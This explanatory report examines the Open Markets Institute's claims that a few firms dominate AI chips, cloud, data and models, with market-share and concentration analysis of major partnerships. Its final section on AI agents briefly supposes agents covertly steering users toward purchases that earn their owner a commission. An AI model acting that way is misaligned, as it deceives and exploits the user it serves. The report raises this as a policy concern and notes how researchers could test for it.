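# Brian Callaci, the Open Markets Institute and monopoly power across the AI stack

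## Who Brian Callaci is and what the Open Markets Institute argues about AI

Brian Callaci is the chief economist of the Open Markets Institute, a nonprofit in Washington and Brussels that campaigns against monopoly. He studies how companies gain power over workers and smaller businesses, and he wrote *Chains of Command* (2026), a history of franchising in the United States. The institute also runs a program on artificial intelligence and argues that a few companies control the chips, cloud computing, data and AI models on which other AI businesses depend, and that these companies use their control to favor their own products and keep rivals out. The institute's AI reports are signed by Callaci's colleagues or by the institute itself, while his own signed work is about other industries.

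### Callaci's work on franchising and labor

Brian Callaci earned his doctorate in economics at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, according to his Open Markets Institute page. Before joining the institute, he worked at the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions, and at Workers United, an affiliate of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU).

His main subject is a puzzle about companies like McDonald's. Its restaurants look and run alike everywhere, yet most belong to franchisees: separate businesses that hire the staff and pay the company (the franchisor) for the use of its brand. The uniformity comes from contracts. A vertical restraint is a contract term by which one firm limits what its supplier, distributor or customer may do. Callaci and Vaheesan, in *How Antitrust Can Help Tame Capital and Empower Labor*, give McDonald's as their example. Its contracts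 limit franchisees' freedom to set prices and to choose suppliers and opening hours, and until recently they also barred franchisees from recruiting one another's workers. (Sandeep Vaheesan is the institute's legal director and Callaci's frequent co-author.)

In *What Do Franchisees Do?*, Callaci argues that this arrangement lets a brand control working conditions for people it does not employ. Some restraints weaken franchisees' bargaining position, so owners work extraordinarily hard to stay in business. Others take away most of the decisions business owners would normally make, leaving labor costs as the main thing they can still cut. The franchisor collects its fees either way. US labor law generally gives workers bargaining rights only against their immediate employer and bars them from collective action against the franchisor, even though the franchisor sets the terms.

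*Chains of Command* describes how this became legal. According to Facundo's (2026) review in *The American Prospect*, the story begins in 1959, when early franchisors formed the International Franchise Association to protect themselves from antitrust enforcement and organized labor. At the time, the law presumed that a franchisor's restrictions on a franchisee's business were illegal. The Supreme Court ended that presumption in 1977 in *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania*, a dispute between a television maker and a chain of electronics stores, and told courts to weigh the harm case by case. Robert Bork, later the best-known advocate of a narrower antitrust law, had addressed the association's first legal symposium on the subject in 1962. Callaci calls it "less clear" how closely Bork and his allies coordinated their legal strategy with the franchisors.

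A California case shows what the franchisors gained. A teenage worker at a Domino's franchise sued over sexual harassment and assault by a supervisor, and the franchisee declared bankruptcy. One court held Domino's itself liable because it exercised so much control over the franchisee. A later court reversed that ruling, citing the franchise model's importance to the state.

Recent data support the part of the argument about control over franchisees. In *The Balance of Power in Franchising*, Norlander, Pinto and Steinbaum (2026) coded more than 20 contract provisions across 4,500 chains from 2009 to 2024 and surveyed over 300 franchisees. In 2009 more than half of the chains promised franchisees an exclusive territory, but by 2024 only about a fifth did. Limits on what franchisees could charge, where they could buy supplies and what they could sell became nearly universal. Fees also rose,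 and the chains did not grow faster, so franchisees do not seem to have got anything in return.

The step from controlling the franchisee to controlling the worker is more contested. *Chains of Command*, a rebuttal from MSA Worldwide, a consultancy that serves the franchise industry, argues that brand standards have a basis in federal law and are not control over employment. The consultancy has an obvious interest, but the objection has some merit, because a company that licenses its name has to police the quality of what others sell under it. That would justify rules about ingredients and kitchens, but it is harder to see how it would justify a ban on hiring another restaurant's workers.

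In his articles with Vaheesan, Callaci argues more broadly that antitrust law should also protect suppliers and workers. Since the 1980s, US courts and enforcers have mostly followed the "consumer welfare standard", judging a firm's conduct mainly by whether it raises consumer prices or reduces output. Callaci and Vaheesan object that a firm can pass this test while it squeezes its suppliers and their workers. They cite an estimate that the growing buying power of large retailers explains about 10% of the gap that opened between American productivity and wages from 1978 to 2014. They want enforcers to block mergers that harm workers, as a court did in 2022 when it stopped Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster because authors would have earned less. They also want the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, to restrict vertical restraints again.

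In a commentary on the government's draft merger guidelines, Callaci and Vaheesan add that layoffs should not count as an "efficiency" in a merger's favor, and that agencies should treat unions as expert witnesses on their industries. Some unions wanted regulators to consider abusive contract terms a sign of market power when reviewing mergers, but Callaci and Vaheesan would have the agencies prohibit the terms outright.

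The interests of workers and of competition do not always align, as their own example shows. When Microsoft tried to buy the game company Activision, the Communications Workers of America won a promise that Microsoft would not interfere with unionizing there. The FTC still sued to block the deal because it expected the deal to harm rival game companies and people who buy games.

Callaci's more recent public work covers similar topics. He discussed franchising in a 2026 interview on the Pitchfork Economics podcast, and *Rethinking State Capacity* (2026), which he wrote with Vaheesan, addresses the debate over why American government moves slowly.

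### The institute's documents on AI

The Open Markets Institute regularly published reports and briefs on AI between 2023 and 2026. The dates below from February to September 2026 come from its *Reports & White Papers* list.

- November 2023: the Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023), a joint report with its Center for Journalism and Liberty. The announcement names no individual authors.
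- 2024: *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, on particular anticompetitive practices.
- Undated, but later than the 2024 report: *AI and Market Concentration*, by Max von Thun, Courtney Radsch and Michelle Nie. Von Thun directs the institute's European office and Radsch directs the journalism center.
- March 2025: the Open Markets Institute's *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), a response to the White House's call for views on its AI Action Plan.
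- February 2026: *Taming the Hyperscalers*, by von Thun and George Colville, on the European cloud market. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google.
- May 2026: *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, by Matthew Scherer, on what governments should do if AI investment turns out to be a bubble.
- June 2026: Sally Hubbard's report on AI agents, which the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* announced. Agents are AI systems that act for a user, for instance by making purchases.
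- September 2026: two briefs on European policy, one by Colville on cloud computing and one by Giorgos Verdi, Colville and Dora Wierzbicka on dependence on foreign technology.
- November 2026: the Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026), on monopoly in AI agents. Colville presented it as joint work in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026).

High prices are a small part of these writers' concerns. The Open Markets Institute's 2023 report listed harms including misinformation, the decline of journalism, lost pay for creative work and the fragility of systems that rely on very few suppliers. In its 2025 submission, the institute added censorship, arguing that a cloud company can cut off a customer who then has few other places to go. A test that looked only at consumer prices would miss most of these harms, so the institute's case on AI,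 like Callaci and Vaheesan's on labor, depends on a wider view of what competition law should protect.

### The AI stack

The "AI stack" is the set of layers on which an AI product depends. For example, a small firm might sell lawyers an assistant that summarizes contracts. The assistant is an application, at the top of the stack. The firm probably pays an outside developer for access to a foundation model, which is a large AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses.

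The developer needed an enormous amount of computing to train that model, meaning to set its parameters by running through the data. It needs more every time the assistant answers a question. Most AI companies rent this computing from a cloud company, which owns the data centers and sells their use over the internet. The data centers run on specialized chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the main seller of those. So part of what a lawyer pays for a contract summary passes through the model developer and the cloud company to the chipmaker.

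Data fits this picture less neatly than the other layers, which have recognizable sellers and prices. Training data comes from the public web, licensed archives, and the records that companies like Google and Meta hold from their billions of users. It still counts as a layer because developers cannot do without it and some of the most useful data is not for sale.

A few economic terms recur in the argument about these layers. Concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for a market's sales. Market power is a firm's ability to set prices or terms that competition would not allow. The two often go together, but a firm with a large share may have little market power if its customers can easily leave or new suppliers can quickly enter. A bottleneck is an input that rivals need and can get from only a few suppliers. Vertical integration is one firm's ownership of several layers of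 the same supply chain, as when a cloud company also develops foundation models. It differs from the vertical restraints in Callaci's work, in which the firms stay separate and one controls another by contract.

### The argument in four claims

Put in order, the institute's argument runs like this:

1. A few firms dominate each layer of the stack.
2. Many of the same firms operate in several layers at once.
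3. They use their position in one layer to favor their own products in another.
4. This protects them from future competitors, so that their dominance lasts.

As evidence of concentration, the Open Markets Institute said in 2025 that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together held two-thirds of the world cloud computing market and that Nvidia held 90% of the GPU market. The institute explains this concentration on its program page, *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest*, by arguing that foundation models take so much computing power, data and capital that a few giants can "vertically integrate and lock in their market positions".

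The claim that the same firms span the layers needs separate evidence, since high shares in each layer would not prove it. Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, made that claim at an event the institute co-hosted in November 2023. The AI Now Institute's *The AI Supply Chain* reports that he described big technology companies as owning or controlling most of what it takes to dominate AI, from semiconductors through cloud computing and foundation models to the interface that users see. Google fits this description well, but other important firms do not. Nvidia leads in chips but is not among the three big cloud companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which the Open Markets Institute lists among the corporations leading AI, started as model developers. The Open Markets Institute responds that the giants reach into other layers by contract and investment as well as by ownership, and it calls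 their "partnerships" with AI startups de facto mergers. If a cloud company's stake in a model developer amounts to control, far fewer firms control the stack than if the developer remains a real competitor.

A company can favor its own products in two ways. It can cut rivals off from an input or make it more expensive for them, which economists call foreclosure, or it can give its own product better treatment on a platform that rivals also depend on, which is called self-preferencing. The Open Markets Institute is describing foreclosure when it warns that cloud companies can use their control of computing power to help their own services and "pick winners". A cloud company with its own model has a possible motive to do this, but not always a sufficient one, partly because it loses a rival developer's rental payments if it refuses to serve them. The refusal is profitable only if enough of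 the developer's customers switch to the cloud company's model, at a good enough margin, to make up the loss.

Colville is more concerned with self-preferencing. He argues that Google, Microsoft and Meta can build their personal agents into the phones, browsers, email and messaging services that people already use, and that no newcomer can match this. Apple is a partial counterexample. It owns one of the most valuable platforms, but Colville himself notes that it is still struggling to make its assistant, Siri, work. OpenAI and Anthropic, meanwhile, have released personal agents. Owning a platform looks like a large advantage in getting an agent to users, but the company still has to build one that works.

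The last claim is about entrenchment, the use of present dominance to prevent future competition. The Open Markets Institute points to large companies buying promising startups and to "acqui-hires", in which they hire a startup's key people without buying the company. It expects the result to resemble the first two decades of the internet, which ended with concentrated markets in search and social media. The institute's writers differ on how far this has gone. The 2023 report said that a handful of companies "have already positioned themselves to control the future of artificial intelligence". Colville, writing three years later about agents, says the dangers are smaller if users can easily switch agents, but become daunting if one or a few firms win and users get locked in.

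Scherer's report on a possible AI bubble adds a further complication, because entrenched firms should be able to count on their profits, while a bubble means investors have overestimated profits. There could still be both entrenched firms and a bubble if a crash wiped out the startups and the companies with revenue from search, advertising or cloud services survived.

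## What market shares, prices and entry show at each layer

The institute claims that a few firms dominate each layer of the AI stack. The evidence for this is strong for chips, fairly strong for cloud computing and weaker for foundation models. For data, there are no sales figures to check the claim against. These findings depend heavily on how each market is defined, and one of the institute's two main figures, Nvidia's 90%, comes from the wrong market.

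### Cloud computing

In March 2025, the Open Markets Institute said that Google, Amazon and Microsoft held two-thirds of the cloud market, a figure it took from a 2024 release by Synergy Research Group, which tracks cloud revenue. Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives slightly lower worldwide figures for the three companies' share of business spending on cloud infrastructure: 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025.

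*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy's latest estimates, which give Amazon 26% of the cloud market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% in the third quarter of 2026, or 61% together. The total has barely moved in three years, but Google gained three points in a year and Amazon lost three. Amazon's cloud revenue still grew by 39%, but it lost share because the whole market grew by 55%, to $168 billion for the quarter.

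That growth has also drawn in new companies. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, now has 3% of the market, and Anthropic and CoreWeave have 2% each. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many of the newcomers will find it hard to make a profit and that he expects consolidation. Anthropic is an odd example of entry because it rents a great deal of computing from the large cloud companies, so some of what its customers pay goes to its supposed competitors.

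Other counts give the big three a larger share. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* puts it at 74% for 2023, 13 points above Synergy's figure for the third quarter of that year. The brief takes the number from another paper, and a narrower definition of the market may explain the difference. Synergy itself reported 72% in 2022 when it counted only public cloud services, according to *Synergy*, a blog post from the engineering society IEEE ComSoc.

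None of these figures exactly measures the market that matters for AI. Synergy's total includes databases and ordinary business computing, while a company that wants to train a large model needs thousands of specialized chips working together. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is better evidence for the institute than the cloud shares because it shows rising concentration. But it measures who owns the chips rather than how many are available to rent. Meta, for example, uses most of its chips for its own products, so startups can't rent them.

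### How concentrated is that?

US antitrust agencies usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market with many small firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 20% of the market adds 400 points, while ten firms with 2% each add a total of 40.

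With the latest cloud shares, the three largest firms give:

26² + 19² + 16² = 676 + 361 + 256 = 1,293

The other firms that Haranas lists add about 65 points, bringing the total to roughly 1,360. A year earlier, the three largest firms had shares of 29%, 20% and 13%, which alone contributed 1,410 points, so the market has become slightly less concentrated by this measure.

US antitrust agencies generally consider a market "moderately concentrated" if it scores between 1,000 and 1,800 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index and "highly concentrated" above that, according to the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024). The 1,800-point threshold comes from the 2023 merger guidelines. *Here to Stay?* (2025), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, reported that the Trump administration's antitrust officials confirmed in February 2025 that the guidelines would stay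 in effect. They still shape merger reviews, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*.

On Synergy's figures, the cloud market is moderately concentrated. But if the three firms have 74% of the market, as in the OECD's brief, the index is at least 1,825 even if they split that share equally. The market can therefore count as either moderately or highly concentrated, depending on which services are included.

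The guidelines use the index mainly to judge mergers. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut the presumption. The increase equals twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares, so a merger of Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses would add 2 × 19 × 16 = 608 points and easily fail both tests.

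The test may not catch the deals the institute worries about most, in which a giant buys a promising newcomer. If Amazon bought CoreWeave, the index would rise by 2 × 26 × 2 = 104 points, which counts as a "significant" increase. But the index would stay below 1,800 and Amazon's share would be 28%, so the presumption would not apply. The agencies could still challenge the deal on other evidence.

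### Chips

The Open Markets Institute's 90% figure for Nvidia has a sourcing problem. The institute presented it as Nvidia's share of the chips used to optimize data centers for AI, and cited a December 2024 Yahoo Finance story in a footnote. A GuruFocus story with the same headline, *NVIDIA Crushes Rivals* (2024), attributes the number to the analyst firm Jon Peddie Research.

The 90% figure is Nvidia's share of add-in graphics boards for personal computers, which people buy largely for gaming, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s AIB Market Share Grows To 90% As Total GPU Shipments Declined*. *Q3’24 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -14.5% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2024) describes a market of 8.1 million of these boards.

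The difference matters because the two markets can move in opposite directions. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of PC graphics boards fell 9.9% while those of data center GPU boards rose 29% (Peddie, 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*). Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* reported that Nvidia's share of desktop cards was again 90% in the second quarter of 2026, but we can infer little about AI from that figure.

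The institute's conclusion is still probably right. The OECD also puts Nvidia's share of the GPU market at 90% in 2023, in a discussion of specialized chips and cloud computing. That share alone adds 8,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, more than four times the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

One could object that GPUs are too narrow a category. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has its own as well. At the end of 2025 Google held more AI computing than any other company, mainly because of its TPUs, according to Epoch AI. Counting these chips would reduce Nvidia's share, but almost certainly not by enough to change the verdict. A firm pushes the index past 1,800 by itself once it has about 42% of a market, and Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's chips still make up most of the world's AI computing. (That is a share of installed computing and not of sales,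 so the comparison is rough.)

Nvidia's power over its customers varies with their size. Around half of its revenue from flagship AI chips between 2023 and 2025 came from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to Epoch AI. Customers that large can bargain, and some can threaten to use their own chips instead, but small cloud companies and startups can do neither.

Chip manufacturing is more concentrated than chip design. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's AI chips and also makes advanced chips for AMD, Google and Amazon, so a customer who switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on the same manufacturer. This fits the institute's claim about concentration better than its claim about self-preferencing, because TSMC could charge high prices but has no cloud services or AI models of its own to favor.

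### Data

The institute gives no market share for data, and it is unclear what such a share would measure. User data and published content also raise different problems.

The concern with user data, the records that platforms hold on their users, is that a company with more users might collect more training data, build a better model and so attract even more users. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) sets out this argument in order to dispute the conclusion that AI tends toward monopoly. Experience so far supports their view. Anthropic has no search engine or social network, yet in December 2026 it had the highest-scoring public model on the index that Raschka uses below. User data may matter more for personal agents, which need access to one person's messages and calendar.

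Published content, such as books, news articles and websites, has a huge number of owners, and no seller dominates. The Open Markets Institute's complaint is about AI developers, which it says often collect creative work without permission, payment or credit. Because many small suppliers face a few large companies, this part of the institute's case on AI is closer than most to the situation of suppliers and workers in Callaci's articles with Vaheesan.

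Licensing would pay creators, but it could weaken competition among developers. The OECD warns that exclusive data partnerships can cut rivals off from high-quality data, and a startup cannot outbid Google for an archive. Even without exclusive deals, large companies can more easily pay a large licensing bill. The institute wants both stronger copyright protection and more new entrants, and these goals may conflict.

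### Foundation models

Developers disclose too little for anyone to calculate reliable market shares for models, and the OECD calls such data "difficult to obtain". It is possible to count the developers, but the number depends heavily on where one draws the market's boundary.

Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use through a service but cannot download. With four firms, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is at least 2,500 however they divide the market, so by this count the market is highly concentrated. The OECD counts every developer of language models for cognitive tasks, such as reasoning and coding, and found 47 in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. If those 47 had equal shares, the index would be about 213. Their shares are surely very unequal, so the actual index is much higher, but the rising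 count shows that companies keep entering.

The OECD's price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The index adjusts for quality, so a better model at the same price counts as a price cut. The OECD also found that the number of developers offering the best performance available at a given price rose from two to eight in three years, and that a developer typically keeps its place among them for only a few months.

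Changes in which firm leads are stronger evidence of competition than falling prices. Even a monopolist will usually cut its price when its costs fall, and better chips and software have made models much cheaper to run. It is harder to explain why a firm with secure market power would keep losing its lead. Developers also charge by the token, a fragment of text, and the OECD points out that AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so a customer's total bill can rise even as the price per token falls.

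Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, limit what closed developers can charge. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag by finding when a public closed model had first reached its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

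The gap shows no obvious sign of closing. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 model, was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer. Other measures give somewhat larger numbers. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Barry's separate analysis for the group, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in cybersecurity.

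Whether a few months matter depends on the customer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on another index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla has long promoted open software, but its report also identifies where closed models are still ahead. It found that both kinds can handle tasks measured at under eight hours, but that open models take about four months longer to reach the 8-to-12-hour range. If a closed developer raises its price, a law firm that wants contract summaries probably has a cheap alternative, but a company that needs the most capable model does not. According to Interconnects, many people still pay for the best closed model.

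### Competition among dependent firms

The evidence on models is the strongest part of the case against the Open Markets Institute. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research center that often argues against antitrust intervention in technology, published *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* on its blog. The post says that predictions of monopoly have "outpaced the evidence". It argues that several years into the boom, regulators have investigated and companies have invested heavily, but nobody has demonstrated durable market power or harm to competition. It also argues that AI should make people reconsider older assumptions about digital markets, including the idea that data keeps out new competitors.

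This argument is persuasive for models, where leaders change every few months, but much less so for chips, where Nvidia's position has lasted for years. A market can be worth worrying about before anyone has proved harm. The institute's most important claim is also a prediction that today's large firms will prevent competition later. A few years of strong competition among model developers is evidence against that prediction but not enough to disprove it.

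The OECD takes a position between the institute and its critics. It describes a "mixed picture" in which models have shown real dynamism while chips, cloud computing and data carry risks that it expects to intensify. It thinks the key question is whether new firms will still be able to challenge the leaders, and it warns that companies active in several layers can weaken competition even while model prices fall. It also thinks that acting too early could hamper innovation and that acting too late could let concentration become hard to undo. The institute and its critics disagree mainly about which mistake would be worse.

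The institute's best reply to the evidence on models is that developers compete with one another but all depend on the concentrated layers below. Replacing those layers would be extremely expensive. The OECD cites figures showing that the five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. It adds that the few integrated firms that own AI infrastructure may cope better than smaller rivals with rising energy costs and tighter financing. A developer with a leading model could still face higher bills from its suppliers when money is hardest to raise.

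Open-weight models do not remove this dependence. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but most businesses would have to rent computing power to run it at scale, often from the same cloud companies. Amazon can earn money whether a customer picks a closed model or an open one, and it also develops its own models.

How much power suppliers have over a developer that relies on outside computing depends on how many suppliers it uses and how easily it could move its work between them. Cloud companies and chipmakers have good reason to compete for a leading developer's business because it is a valuable customer. Spreading its spending over several suppliers gives a developer some protection, which it would mostly lack if it were tied to a single company's chips and data centers.

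## What deals and business conduct show about self-preferencing and lock-in

How easily a model developer can change suppliers depends partly on its contracts. The best-known of these, between Microsoft and OpenAI, has become much less exclusive since 2024, but developers have promised to spend enormous sums with particular cloud companies. There is public evidence that suppliers have ways to hold back rival developers, and sometimes a reason to, but much less evidence that they have done so.

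### How a company can use one layer against rivals in another

*Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024) gives the institute's most detailed account of the methods. The most direct is to refuse to supply a rival or to ration what it gets. When AI chips were scarce, the tech giants could outbid smaller companies, and dominant chipmakers could decide "with little transparency" who got them. Rationing is harder to prove than an outright refusal because a supplier cannot fill every order during a shortage.

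A company can also bundle a new product with one that people already use. Microsoft built its Copilot assistant into Office, Google combined its Gemini chatbot with search, and Meta put chatbots into WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram. Many users will find this convenient, but it becomes a competition problem if rivals have no comparable way to reach the same people.

In 2024 exclusive terms required OpenAI to use Microsoft's cloud, Azure, so other cloud companies could not compete for its business. Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not appear to include such a restriction, although Amazon's cloud customers got fuller access to Anthropic's models than other customers did.

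Customers can be locked in without an exclusive contract. Developers program Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software, so a team with years of CUDA code has to adapt and retest that code before moving to another company's chips. Investment can have a similar effect. A startup that cannot afford to train a large model takes money and computing from a cloud company, which gets a stake in the startup, early or special access to its technology, and a large customer.

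Finally, a company can hire a startup's staff instead of buying the startup, which is known as an acqui-hire. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the chief executive and much of the workforce of Inflection, a model developer, and agreed to pay the company about $650 million. Von Thun and Hanley say this gave Microsoft most of Inflection's value. They list similar deals at Adept and Character.AI.

Model developers can use some of these methods too. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* points out that companies like Anthropic sell models to software firms and also sell applications that compete with them, such as the coding tool Claude Code. Such a supplier could cut off its customers. The Open Markets Institute's argument is mostly about the older giants, but the startups that might challenge them also pose this risk.

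Von Thun and Hanley say that many of these practices are under way, while others are "potential areas of concern" that they infer from the same companies' past conduct in other markets.

### When refusing a rival pays

An invented example shows when a cloud company would gain by cutting off a rival. Suppose the company rents computing to a rival model developer and also sells its own model. It makes $20 in profit on the computing behind each of the rival's sales, and $50 whenever its own model wins an equivalent sale. The rival makes 100 sales a month, so the cloud company makes $2,000 in profit from it each month.

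If the cloud company refuses to serve the rival, and the rival has nowhere else to go, the $2,000 disappears. Each customer who moves to the cloud company's model brings in $50. The share of the lost sales that it must win to break even is therefore:

$20 ÷ $50 = 40%

If 30 of the 100 customers come over, the cloud company earns $1,500 and has lost $500 by refusing. If 60 come over, it earns $3,000 and has gained $1,000. The other customers might choose a third developer's model or stop buying.

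If the rival can move to another cloud quickly enough to keep half of its customers, the cloud company still loses the whole $2,000, but only 50 customers are looking for a new model. To profit from refusing to serve the rival, it needs to win more than 40 of those 50, or 80%. If the rival keeps 60 customers or more, refusing cannot be profitable, because at most 40 are left to win and winning all 40 would only make up the loss.

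Scarcity has the opposite effect. If other customers are waiting for computing and will pay the same price, the cloud company can rent out the freed capacity at once. If only 10 of the rival's customers switch to the cloud company's model, it earns $500 from them and $1,800 from renting out the capacity that the other 90 sales used to need, for a total of $2,300. Winning even a few customers is therefore enough. A rival will also struggle to find another cloud, so the institute's concern is much more plausible when computing is scarce.

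If the cloud company owns a quarter of the rival's shares and the rival makes $40 on each sale, each sale the rival loses costs the cloud company another $10, which raises the break-even share to 60%. The investments that von Thun and Hanley criticize should therefore make an outright refusal less likely. Their main worry about investments is that partners who profit from each other's success will stop competing with each other.

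The example leaves out long-run incentives. A company might accept a short-term loss to get rid of a future competitor, or it might keep serving a rival because its other customers would otherwise worry about being cut off next.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. It has committed $13 billion and had paid $11.9 billion of that by June 30, 2026, according to an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (陆, 2026, *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*). In October 2025, Microsoft announced that OpenAI would buy $250 billion of Azure services.

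The two companies loosened their partnership on April 27, 2026. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced:

- OpenAI can offer all its products through any cloud company. Azure remains its primary cloud and normally gets new products first.
- Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own.

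OpenAI had started to spread its business before then. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds. In February 2026, Amazon had said it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

These changes count against part of von Thun and Hanley's argument. They wrote in 2024 that OpenAI had "little, if any, incentive to compete aggressively with Microsoft", and that Microsoft would be reluctant to build its own frontier models. They could point to Microsoft retiring its Cortana assistant after launching Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's technology. But Microsoft has since invested in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and in June 2026 it released seven models of its own, which may not match OpenAI's best but handle work including image editing, speech and coding.

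Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it, so their partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation.

Microsoft has also come to depend on OpenAI. It received $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, which 陆 estimates was about 70% of its AI revenue. The total includes OpenAI's revenue-share payments, so not all of it is for computing. In the following quarter the figure was $10 billion, or 11% of Microsoft's revenue, which was more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). If Microsoft cut OpenAI off, it would need a very large amount of new sales to replace that revenue.

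Although OpenAI can now use any cloud, a $250 billion purchase commitment could tie up a large part of its computing budget for years. How much this limits OpenAI depends on its total computing needs and how far it can delay or reduce the purchases.

### Investments tied to purchases

In September 2025, Nvidia announced a letter of intent to make an even larger investment, of up to $100 billion, in OpenAI. It would invest the money in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of data center capacity running on Nvidia's systems. OpenAI could have spent much of the money on Nvidia's chips. Critics saw the deal as Nvidia financing its own sales and giving its most prominent customer a reason not to buy elsewhere.

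Nvidia's proposal to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was a letter of intent, which did not bind the companies to complete a deal. Within weeks, OpenAI also agreed to buy chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI as part of a wider funding round. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the next month that the full $100 billion was probably no longer on offer. The original proposal shows what Nvidia was willing to consider, but it is poor evidence of actual lock-in.

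Amazon had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic when it announced another $5 billion in April 2026, with up to $20 billion more to follow. At the same time, Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years. That is about three times Amazon's maximum total investment, so Amazon would be getting back more than its own money. 陆 adds that the deal should help Amazon expand the use of its own chips. If Anthropic adapts its software to those chips, leaving Amazon could become harder. Wider use of Amazon's chips could also weaken Nvidia's hold on the chip market, so a contract that locks in a developer at one layer may increase competition at another.

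The most authoritative study of such deals is the FTC staff's January 2025 report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The agency had used its legal power to demand information from the companies about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained various rights to equity, revenue, consultation and control, and in some cases exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch providers, reduce other companies' access to computing and talent, and give cloud companies sensitive information about developers' technology and business.

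This supports von Thun and Hanley's description of the contracts, but the warnings were about what might happen, and the staff did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. The closest thing to proven misconduct is in an older market, search, where a US judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly by paying other companies to make its search engine the default on phones and browsers. That ruling makes it reasonable to watch for similar contracts in AI, but it does not establish that Google's AI business has done the same.

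### AI agents

The Open Markets Institute's most recent reports apply the argument to AI agents. Sally Hubbard's June 2026 report starts from the legal meaning of "agent". Real estate agents and lawyers have duties to their clients, but a company that provides an AI agent may profit by steering the user. In one example from the institute's announcement, an agent buys an airline ticket, and the user may not know whether it found the best fare or chose one that earned its owner a commission. An agent might also have more information than the airline does about how much the user would pay.

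Users would have trouble noticing this form of self-preferencing. On a page of search results, people can at least see the alternatives, but an agent may show them only the finished purchase. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) raises the same concern independently of the institute and finds that developers have no obligation to disclose such conflicts of interest. But outside researchers could test for it fairly easily by giving the same shopping tasks to agents from companies with and without their own marketplaces, then comparing what the agents bought and how much they paid.

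*Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* is more about who will control the agents. Colville describes a future in which people shop, read the news and use government services through one assistant. Its owner could charge merchants high commissions, favor advertisers, or use personal data to set a different price for each customer. He counts 29 Google products around the company's assistant, including Gmail, Maps and Android, and 18 Microsoft products around Copilot. These counts show how many places each company could promote its agent or gather data for it, but not how many of those places shut out rival agents.

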